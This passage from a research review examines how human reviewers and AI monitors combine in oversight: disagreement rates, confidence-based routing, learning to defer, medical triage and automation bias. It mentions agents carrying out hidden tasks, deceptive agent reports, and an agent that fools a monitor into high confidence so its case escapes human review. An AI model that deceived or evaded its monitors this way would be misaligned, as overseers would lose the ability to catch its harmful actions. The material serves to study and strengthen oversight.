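People and the AI gave different verdicts on about 60% of the agent records, more than the 50% expected from coin flips. They may notice very different things, but some of the measured disagreement may come from the answer key. The key counted a record as deceptive only if the agent had succeeded at its hidden task, so a reviewer who correctly noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues used records from the same source, and when they reread one where assisted raters had apparently trusted the AI too much, they found that the agent had done what the AI described.

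In the study by Shi and colleagues, three patterns stand out when the comparison is with Sonnet:

- **Household robots.** Where the instruction named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, with just one the other way round.
- **Reports by agents.** In one set of messages where an agent explained its own decision, people cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet flagged as deceptive, and wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet cleared. Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.
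- **Cultural knowledge.** Reviewers marked each of several proposed answers as true or false, and 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people won 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, it won 133 and people won 20.

The 48, 31 and 96 cases together make up nearly half of all the test questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet, but people may not be the only way to correct them. People were stricter than Sonnet on the robot tasks, refusing 63 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused three that people accepted. They were more lenient than Sonnet on the agents' reports. Both the strictness on the tasks and the leniency on the reports usually led to the right answer.

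Two reviewers with the same knowledge will make different errors if one is stricter than the other. The developer might be able to fix such errors by instructing the model to refuse more robot tasks, flag fewer reports, or expect a single true answer to most cultural questions. It would be sensible to try this before hiring people to correct them. The human advantage also depends on the model. Against Gemini, people led on the unsafe robot tasks by only 20 cases to 8.

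Differences in strictness can't explain disagreements over which of two replies the original user preferred, because the reviewer has to choose one either way. When the replies were nearly identical, people matched the user's preference in 42 disagreements and Sonnet in 25. When the replies differed more, Sonnet matched it in 75 and people in 28. Reviewers didn't see the earlier conversation, so it isn't clear that people understood the user's wishes any better in the nearly identical cases.

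In other areas, people could add little. On questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently, drawn from laws and medical sources, the human vote was right 38% of the time and Sonnet 84%. A single opportunity figure for "humans and AI" averages over cases like these and the robot tasks.

### Doctors and scientific reviewers

The online workers in both studies were experienced at rating AI outputs, but most were not experts in what they were judging. On the graduate-level science questions, the human vote in the study by Xu and colleagues was right 44% of the time. Experts might correct more of the AI's errors, or they might struggle with the same cases the AI does.

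Medicine offers some evidence that experts do add something to what AI can do. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with lists from five language models, covering 2,133 written case descriptions. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models. The researchers attribute this result, which meets the standard for complementarity, to doctors and models making different kinds of errors.

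Diagnosis suits this kind of pooling unusually well. There are hundreds of possible answers, so a doctor and a model tend to make different mistakes, and a diagnosis they reach separately is probably right. A judgment about whether an agent's action is safe has only two possible answers, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. The case descriptions were also written in advance, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask questions and notice things that a written description leaves out. A gain from pooling diagnoses therefore doesn't mean that a pair of safety reviewers would gain as much.

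Scientific peer review is closer to the open-ended work of looking for problems. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on thousands of papers with those of the actual reviewers. On papers from the Nature family of journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points matched a point by any given human reviewer, while two human reviewers overlapped by about 29%. At a machine learning conference, the figures were 39% and 35%. GPT-4 is very old by now, but human-AI overlap should still be compared with the overlap between two humans. Low overlap between a person and an AI may only show that any two reviewers pick out different things, not that humans and AIs have complementary strengths. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how many of the unmatched comments were valuable discoveries and how many were mistakes.

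### How much of the opportunity reflects human knowledge

The choice of tasks inflates both opportunity figures. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which models still err often. Xu and colleagues preferred datasets where AI clearly outperformed ordinary people, which raises the override risk, but they also dropped the source on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right. Including it would have lowered their opportunity figure from 8.9% to below 8%.

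In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 37% of Sonnet's errors and wrong on 24% of its correct answers. Suppose these rates stayed the same on a task where the AI is right 96% of the time. In 100 cases, people would be right on about 1.5 of the AI's 4 errors and wrong on about 23 of its 96 correct answers. They would have about 15 chances to introduce an error for every chance to correct one, even though they had become no worse at correcting the AI. In practice the rates would change too, since a task that is easy for the AI may also be easy for people, but the imbalance would probably remain large.

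The raters' use of AI may have had the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues let participants use the web and AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI. Shi and colleagues banned outside help on the robot tasks but don't know what people used on the other tasks. Anyone who consulted a chatbot probably made errors more like the AI's, so the errors of people working without AI might overlap with the AI's less than these studies suggest.

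A harder problem is that guessing can look like complementarity. Suppose an AI gets 65 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and someone answers the same questions by flipping a coin. The coin will be right on about half of the AI's 35 errors, so the opportunity is about 17 cases, compared with 13 for the real people in the study by Shi and colleagues. The error correlation is zero, and a perfect router would score about 83% with the coin, compared with 78% with those people, even though the coin flips carry no information about the answers. Guessing is right less often on questions with more options, but the same problem remains. Guessing may also help explain why the error correlation was lower in the study by Xu and colleagues, even though the people in it were less accurate and corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors.

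People's answers in the study by Shi and colleagues were more informative than coin flips. When the human vote agreed with Sonnet, Sonnet was right at least 69% of the time. When they disagreed, it was right at most 55% of the time. With coin flips, Sonnet's accuracy would have been about the same in both cases. But this doesn't prove that people knew something the AI didn't. Some questions are hard for everyone, and on those Sonnet makes more mistakes and people give more scattered answers. Human disagreement might then only indicate that a question is hard, and the AI's own confidence might already indicate that.

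### A test for human expertise

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Rohan Alur and colleagues describe a way to separate these possibilities. Their method tests whether a person's judgements still help to predict the right answer after accounting for all the information available to the algorithm. If they don't, the person adds only noise or repeats what the algorithm could already work out, however low the correlation between their errors.

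The test works by swapping answers between similar cases:

1. Find pairs of cases that look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
2. Measure how accurate the person was on all these cases.
3. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to exchange the person's two answers, then measure the accuracy again.
4. Repeat the third step many times.

If the person knows nothing useful beyond the algorithm's inputs, the swaps should not change accuracy on average, because the person had no useful way to tell the two cases apart. If the person's real answers are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, the person must have used information missing from those inputs.

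Suppose a team pairs each harmful agent action with a harmless one that the AI monitor gave the same suspicion score. In 40 of the pairs, a reviewer flagged one action and passed the other. A reviewer who was guessing would flag the harmful one in about 20 of those pairs. If the reviewer flagged it in 28, that would be good evidence of knowledge beyond the monitor's score, since guessing would do this well less than 1% of the time. A reviewer can't pass this test by carelessly making unusual errors or by copying the monitor.

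Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but their decisions contained information that the score did not. For example, a doctor might have noticed something while talking with a patient. A comparison of accuracy alone would have suggested that the doctors had nothing to add.

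Oversight needs a slightly different version of the test, because an AI monitor usually reads the same transcript as the person, and no two long transcripts are identical. The team can match cases on the AI's verdict, its confidence and the type of task. The test then shows whether the person adds anything to what the AI reports, which is what the team needs to know. A better AI might still extract the same information from the transcript. Poor matching can also mislead, because even a reviewer with no special insight would pass if the harmful action in each pair was obviously worse in a way that the team failed to match.

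Harmful actions are rare, so a random sample of everyday actions would contain very few useful pairs. It is more practical to start with actions already known to be harmful and match each one to a harmless action with the same AI score. If a reviewer gives different verdicts on half of the pairs, 80 known harmful actions would be enough to produce the 40 such pairs in the example. A team that already tests its monitor on known harmful actions could reuse them to run this test on its human reviewers.

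## Choosing which cases go to people

To choose which cases to send to people, a team has to estimate where a person would do better than the AI and how long each case would take.

### Human time as the scarce resource

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, an idea economists call comparative advantage. In his example, a certain amount of wine takes 80 people a year to make in Portugal and 120 in England, while a certain amount of cloth takes 90 people in Portugal and 100 in England. Portugal is better at both, but it has a limited number of workers, and they produce more value making wine than cloth. It should therefore make wine and buy its cloth from England, which gives England work even though it is less productive at both.

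Human reviewers may not always have useful work beside a better AI. Suppose an AI can check 60 factual answers or 20 agent logs in an hour, and a person can check 10 answers or one log. In the time it takes to check one log, the AI could check three answers and the person could check ten. If the AI had only one hour, it should therefore spend it on logs and leave the answers to the person. But a developer can run a second copy of the AI on the answers for very little money. If the AI is also more accurate on them, giving them to the person only adds mistakes.

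So when AI judgements are nearly free, a case should go to a person only if that person would improve the verdict, and a comparative advantage is not enough. AI judgements can be expensive, for instance when a strong model has to read millions of long agent logs. If the computing budget runs out, Ricardo's argument applies again, and it can make sense to give people cases that the AI would have judged slightly better. Most teams, though, will run out of human time long before they run out of computing.

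The team should therefore rank cases by how much accuracy it expects to gain for each minute of human time:

gain per minute = (h − a) / t

Here h is the chance that the person gets the case right, a is the chance that the AI does, and t is the number of minutes the person needs. If h is below a, the gain is negative, so the case should stay with the AI no matter how much time people have.

Suppose a team has ten hours of reviewing time and two kinds of case. Short cases take one minute each, and people are right on them 3 percentage points more often than the AI. Long cases take ten minutes each, and people are right on them 11 points more often. The team gains more by giving people the short cases, even though people's advantage per case is smaller. In ten hours, people could review 600 short cases and get 18 more right than the AI would, or review 60 long cases and get between 6 and 7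 more right.

If there are only 200 short cases, people should do those first, which adds 6 right answers, and spend the remaining 400 minutes on 40 long cases, which adds about 4 more. The order can also change with the stakes. If a mistake on a long case does three times as much damage, long cases are worth 3.3 points a minute and short cases are worth 3, so people should do the long cases first.

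Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the choice of cases as an optimisation problem of this kind. They point out that it is better to ask which cases to give the algorithm than to compare the average accuracy of people and algorithms, as debates about automation usually do. Choosing the cases requires estimating both the algorithm's and the human's error on each one.

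### Routing by the AI's confidence

The simplest method uses the AI's own confidence to estimate a, and assumes that h changes less from case to case. It has four steps:

1. Get a confidence score for each AI verdict. The team can ask the model how sure it is, or run it several times on the same case and count how often it gives the same answer.
2. Calibrate the scores, so that verdicts given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If past verdicts at 95% confidence were right only 80% of the time, the team relabels 95% as 80%. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to past results, and isotonic regression by fitting a rising staircase.
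3. Set a threshold. The team tries different thresholds on cases with known answers and keeps the one that makes the combined verdicts most accurate. It then checks the result on held-out cases, which played no part in the choice, because a threshold can look good by luck.
4. Accept the AI's verdict above the threshold and send the remaining cases to people.

The best confidence threshold for sending cases to people depends on people's accuracy as much as on the AI's. If people are right on 70% of the cases where the AI is 65% confident, those cases should go to people, but if people are right on only 50% of them, the AI should decide them. A team with little human time should set the threshold lower, so that people see only the cases where they help most.

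Jain and colleagues used this method in their fact-checking study of 1,918 sentences. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They also had 475 people rate the sentences without AI help, which gave about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. The AI's verdict counted if more than 62% of its runs agreed. Otherwise the human majority decided, as it did for 280 sentences. The table shows the results, with the figures for the other 1,638 sentences calculated from the reported ones.

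| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater right | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Human majority right | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Routed verdict right | 71.3% (people) | about 92% (AI) | 89.3% |

Routing the low-confidence sentences to people produced about 30 more correct answers than using the AI alone. This worked because the AI's accuracy fell by more than 30 points on those sentences, while people's accuracy fell by only 11. People were much less accurate than the AI overall, but they were more accurate on these sentences, which the team could pick out in advance.

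The size of the gain is a little uncertain because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. The choice probably didn't create the gain, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. When the researchers collected new ratings from people with more practice, the same threshold gave 90.3%. But that test used the same sentences, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new ones.

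The gain also took a lot of human time. At about 25 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each extra sentence the team got right. Rating all 1,918 sentences took about seven times as long and gave worse results than the AI alone. In a later round, single raters without AI help were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences. One rater per sentence would therefore have provided about 9 of the 11 points gained on those sentences, in less than a fifth of the time.

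### Learning to defer

Routing by confidence can fail if people struggle with the same cases as the AI. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model has low confidence in recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should have decided these cases itself.

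Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, which trains the system to predict the human's errors as well as its own. An older approach, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty each time the model abstains. They show that this amounts to assuming that whoever takes over does equally well on every case. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the human's actual error on each training case.

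Suppose an AI monitor reviews 100 difficult cases involving emotional manipulation and 100 involving hidden code, and is right on 60% of each. People are right on 75% of the manipulation cases and 45% of the code cases. A confidence threshold can't distinguish the two kinds, so it sends all 200 cases to people, which adds 15 right answers on manipulation and loses 15 on code. A system that has learned where people go wrong sends them only the manipulation cases, which adds the 15 right answers without losing any on code.

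Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system. The best rule, if accuracy is all that matters, is to defer whenever the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the chance that the model's favourite answer is right. To learn this rule, they add one more option, "ask the human", to the model's list of possible answers. Let p be the probability that the model gives to each option. For a training case with right answer y, the model's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

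loss = −log p(y) − [human was right] · log p(ask the human)

The bracket equals 1 if the human got that case right and 0 otherwise. The loss always rewards the model for putting probability on the right answer. If the human was right, it also rewards the model for putting probability on asking the human. The probabilities must add up to 1, so putting more on one of these options leaves less for the other.

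With enough data and a flexible enough model, the competition between answering and asking the human gives the right result. Suppose that, for cases of a certain kind, the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the human has an 80% chance. The model learns to assign a probability of 0.7/1.8, or 0.39, to the answer and 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, to asking the human, so it asks the human, who is more likely to be right.

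Training the model and the router together also lets the model specialise in some cases if the human already handles the others perfectly. Mozannar and Sontag expect this to help most when data or model capacity is limited, so it probably matters less for a large AI rater. Many oversight teams also can't retrain their rater because another company owns it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes a two-stage method for this situation, in which the router learns to work with an existing model. The router can choose between several experts, human or AI, with a separate penalty for using each one, which a team could set to reflect the reviewer's time.

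Deferring more selectively can save a lot of human work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. In a test on chest x-rays that might show fluid around the lungs, their version sent 36% of patients to doctors, compared with 69% for the ordinary version, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

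The main difficulty is getting enough data. To learn where people go wrong, the routing system needs human verdicts on many cases with known answers, and reviewers may differ from each other or improve with practice. Madras and colleagues found real human decisions so hard to obtain that they relied partly on simulated ones. Simulated experts can have very regular weaknesses, which may be easier for the system to learn than those of real reviewers.

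### Small gains across varied tasks

Routing achieved little in two later studies, which used much more varied questions than Jain and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues used 40% of their questions to calibrate the confidence of GPT-5-mini and the people, and to choose thresholds. On the remaining 952 questions, their best routing rules were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 77.8% for a perfect router.

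The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions. With one of the best rules, three of them were factual questions that people could look up on the web, and the fourth was a graduate-level science question. Routing did not change the score on any of the other six datasets. The study was also too small to show whether such a gain was real. Xu and colleagues estimated that it had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

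Some simple arithmetic shows how hard the router's task was. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the cases that the router sends to people. Let q be the share of the AI's errors that people get right, and e the share of its right answers that people get wrong. Sending those cases to people changes accuracy on them by

(1 − a)·q − a·e

This is positive only if a is below q/(q + e). In the study by Xu and colleagues, people correctly answered 29% of the cases the AI got wrong, and incorrectly answered about 40% of the cases it got right. If those rates were the same for every case, the router would have to find cases where the AI was right less than 41% of the time. In the study by Shi and colleagues, where people and AI were more evenly matched, the limit would be about 61%.

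Xu and colleagues gained little even from finding cases where the AI was very weak, because those cases were hard for people too. On 122 test questions where the AI was least confident for that type of question, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. In the fact-checking study, people were 11 points ahead of the AI on the low-confidence sentences. This difference probably explains much of why routing worked in the fact-checking study but hardly at all for Xu and colleagues.

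Shi and colleagues tested routing more widely, in 260 configurations that combined eight datasets with different confidence scores, calibration methods and human-AI pairings. In half of the configurations, the people had seen some form of AI help. The routing rules included a fitted threshold, a comparison of the two sides' confidence, and a statistical model that predicted whether each side was right. Even when the researchers picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each configuration, the teams averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sides.

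That average makes routing look slightly worse than it would be in practice, because the better single source may be the human on one dataset and the AI on another, and a team wouldn't always know which to choose. It is simpler to compare routing with using Sonnet for everything. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that chose the side whose answers agreed more with each other, using three votes from unassisted people and five answers from Sonnet. On all 3,163 held-out questions, the rule was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

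This is a real gain, but a perfect router would have reached 79.1%. Almost all the net improvement came from questions about cultural knowledge and facts that people could look up. Routing changed very little on the tasks closest to overseeing AI behaviour, which involved deception and dangerous actions.

Some of the routers almost always chose the AI's answer. One threshold rule used Gemini's answer on 98% of questions. The statistical model always used it, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have supplied. A router that always picks the AI can't make the AI's results worse, and fitting a rule to weak confidence scores can easily produce such a router. A team that adopts a router should check how often it uses each side.

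### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of its cases and reports 80% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing cases to people because right and wrong answers get the same score. Routing requires discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

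Calibration changes the scores' values but not their order, so it can't fix poor discrimination. Xu and colleagues reduced the average gap between their AI's confidence and its accuracy from 18 points to 8, but routing still gained only four questions. They also compared 39 ways of measuring the AI's confidence. The best reached an AUROC of 0.81 on 191 questions from all their task types, but none exceeded 0.52 on the three deception datasets. The AI was right on only 59% of cases in the records of agents at work, while its confidence stayed high.

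In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Their results also show that overall calibration can be misleading. After adjustment, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 4 to 9 points across all tasks combined, but 14 to 18 points within single datasets. Overconfidence on one task can cancel out underconfidence on another, so a team that oversees only one kind of task faces the larger error.

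Even a signal that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones very well would show only when the AI is likely to be wrong, but good routing depends on whether a person is more likely to be right. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on cultural questions, people won 33 times and Sonnet won 17. On reasoning puzzles, people won 11 times and Sonnet won 17. Low agreement among Sonnet's answers was therefore a reason to send the cultural questions to people, but the reasoning puzzles were better left to Sonnet.

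Learning to defer is meant to solve this problem, but it requires predicting human errors, which seems difficult. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict whether a person would answer correctly, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.61. They also trained a router on 794 questions with known results for both Qwen and the people. It chose people 96% of the time and scored higher than both Qwen alone and people alone on only two of the eight datasets. More data might help, but these results give little reason to expect an easy solution.

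### Confident mistakes that people never see

A confidence threshold sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about, so they never see its confident mistakes. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125, more than half, passed without a human check. Sending people all the remaining sentences would not have solved this, because people were right on only 82% of them, while the AI was right on 92%.

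Running the AI several times does not reveal a mistake that it makes every time. On unsafe household robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes answered all five times that the robot should carry out a dangerous instruction. Shi and colleagues found that such unanimous answers prevented people from making 39 corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini. The problem could be worse when an agent is hiding what it does. If the agent fools the monitor completely, the monitor's confidence will be high, and a router based on that confidence will not send the case to a person.

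A different signal can find some of these mistakes. Shi and colleagues trained an extra component for Qwen that reads a question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. They tested it on agent records where the model gave five identical answers 62% of the time. Using agreement among the answers to predict correctness gave an AUROC of 0.56, and the trained component reached 0.67. The researchers estimated that about 0.90 was possible, because the model tended to get the same records right or wrong each time. Most of its mistakes on these records were therefore predictable in principle, but neither method predicted them well.

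Teams can also give people a random sample of the cases on which the AI is confident. This will correct few mistakes directly. It mainly lets teams measure how often the AI is confidently wrong and check whether the threshold still suits incoming cases, which they can't do with the low-confidence cases alone.

### Deferral and triage in medicine

Researchers have tested the choice of cases on a much larger scale in medicine. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC, a system that decides when a hospital's existing diagnostic AI should defer to a clinician. It leaves the AI unchanged. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis from past cases to learn at which scores the clinician tended to be more accurate than the AI. It then sends each new case to whichever of them had the better record at that score.

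CoDoC avoids one weakness of a simple threshold because it measures the clinicians' accuracy at each score instead of assuming that they do well whenever the AI is unsure. On records from breast cancer screening in the UK, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These tests used past records, in which the clinicians had already made their decisions, so the results don't show how clinicians would behave if they knew that the AI had passed them only certain cases.

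A later system for judging liver scarring from CT scans uses a similar idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, which is advanced scarring, and the AI was better at diagnosing the early stages. A decision model that chose between them cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. These medical systems have an advantage over the routers in the oversight studies because each handles one task, on which the strengths of people and AI may be fairly stable, instead of eight very different ones.

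The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, tested a different arrangement on real patients by randomly assigning 105,915 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms had a single reader.

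This approach found more cancers with less work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of screening studies, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. False positives did not rise significantly. In the final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

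Unlike confidence routing, the Swedish rule gives extra human attention to the mammograms with the highest risk, not to those where the AI is least sure. That makes sense when cancer is rare and a second reading of a low-risk image will hardly ever find anything. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, so a person also sees the ones the AI gets confidently wrong. Most oversight teams couldn't copy this part of the design because they have far too many AI outputs for people to read each one.

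Cases that the AI scores low can still turn out to be cancer. In Norwegian screening data, the older version of one AI model gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 94%, but both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version therefore improved only on the cancers that radiologists were already finding. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, so the lower scores were not necessarily all mistakes by the AI.

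The trial compared the AI-supported procedure with two radiologists and had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone. The missing comparison could matter, because another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did.

MASAI also changed two things at once. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software both determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram and gave them decision support. Removing the second reader saved work but is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found. The decision support probably helped the remaining radiologists find the extra cancers, though the trial can't separate the two effects.

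## How seeing the AI's answer changes a person's judgement

Many oversight teams show the reviewer the AI's verdict and then ask for a final decision, instead of routing cases. Seeing the verdict sometimes leads reviewers to correct a mistake, but it can also lead them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Results from 106 experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In over 95% of the human-AI teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

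Teams of people and AI outperformed either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Both results appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person shown the AI's answer |
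|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would have scored the same 69% on the hotel reviews by using the AI's answer for a random 78% of the reviews and their own for the rest, so their choices about when to trust the AI seem to have added nothing. On the birds, people with the AI's help scored 90%, which is higher than either people or the AI scored alone. Random mixing could not produce that score, so people must have been able to tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it, which fits both results.

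This is a problem for AI oversight, where the AI is often stronger than the human. Oversight also consists mostly of choosing between fixed options, such as safe or unsafe. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks of this kind and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though the gain was not statistically significant.

The experiments end in June 2023, and most of them used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which might have meant that teams were improving. The newer data in *AutoAnalysis*, which cover only generative AI, don't support this. The average loss of 0.35 mentioned earlier was larger than in the older experiments, and leaving out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 reduced it to 0.20.

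### Automation bias in the cockpit

One cause of such losses is automation bias, which psychologists described in the 1990s while studying pilots. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error).

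Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that monitored the flight and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The instruments were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

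The groups with and without the aid faced the same events, so general carelessness can't explain the omissions. *Automation*, a report on this research, attributes them to the presence of the aid. It also notes that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid made no error. An aid can therefore help in most cases and still make people worse at catching its failures, which is what a human overseer is there to do.

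Professional airline pilots made these errors too. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When a display falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no sign of a fire. Afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An AI developer should be cautious about asking reviewers why they approved something, since they may sincerely describe checks they didn't make.

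Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots who felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they noticed this only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful people tend to feel responsible.

### Mammograms with missing or wrong prompts

Researchers have observed both kinds of error among medical specialists. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers examined the same cases without them. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. The readers with the software found fewer cancers than those without it, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software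 failed to mark correctly. The readers with the software seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy.

The two groups were different people, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap. In ordinary screening, the software would also fail on a much smaller share of cancers, and its correct marks might outweigh the harm. But these readers did worst on the cases that matter most when a person is added to catch the software's misses.

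*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that tested wrong advice instead of missing marks. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it was. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct score.

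| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. A company that tests its reviewers mainly on cases the AI gets right could therefore miss which reviewers can catch its mistakes.

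The figures overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. The AI was also wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and radiologists who used such a product for months might learn to distrust it.

### Wrong answers from language models

Over-reliance means being wrong more often with AI than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group that works unaided. In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked without AI. The others could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

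People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so its wrong answers made them less accurate than people with no assistant. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving feedback after each puzzle did not remove the pattern.

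These figures also show how an assistant can improve people's accuracy and still do better without them. If people used an assistant that was right a share p of the time in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.710p + 0.315(1 − p)

People's accuracy with the assistant is higher than their unaided accuracy once the assistant is right more than 36% of the time, but lower than the assistant's own accuracy once it is right more than 52% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would get 67% right, which is 21 points better than working alone and 23 points worse than the assistant. In practice, people would probably consult such a good assistant more often, which would narrow the gap. Still, most of the shortfall in this example comes from the assistant's right answers that people didn't use.

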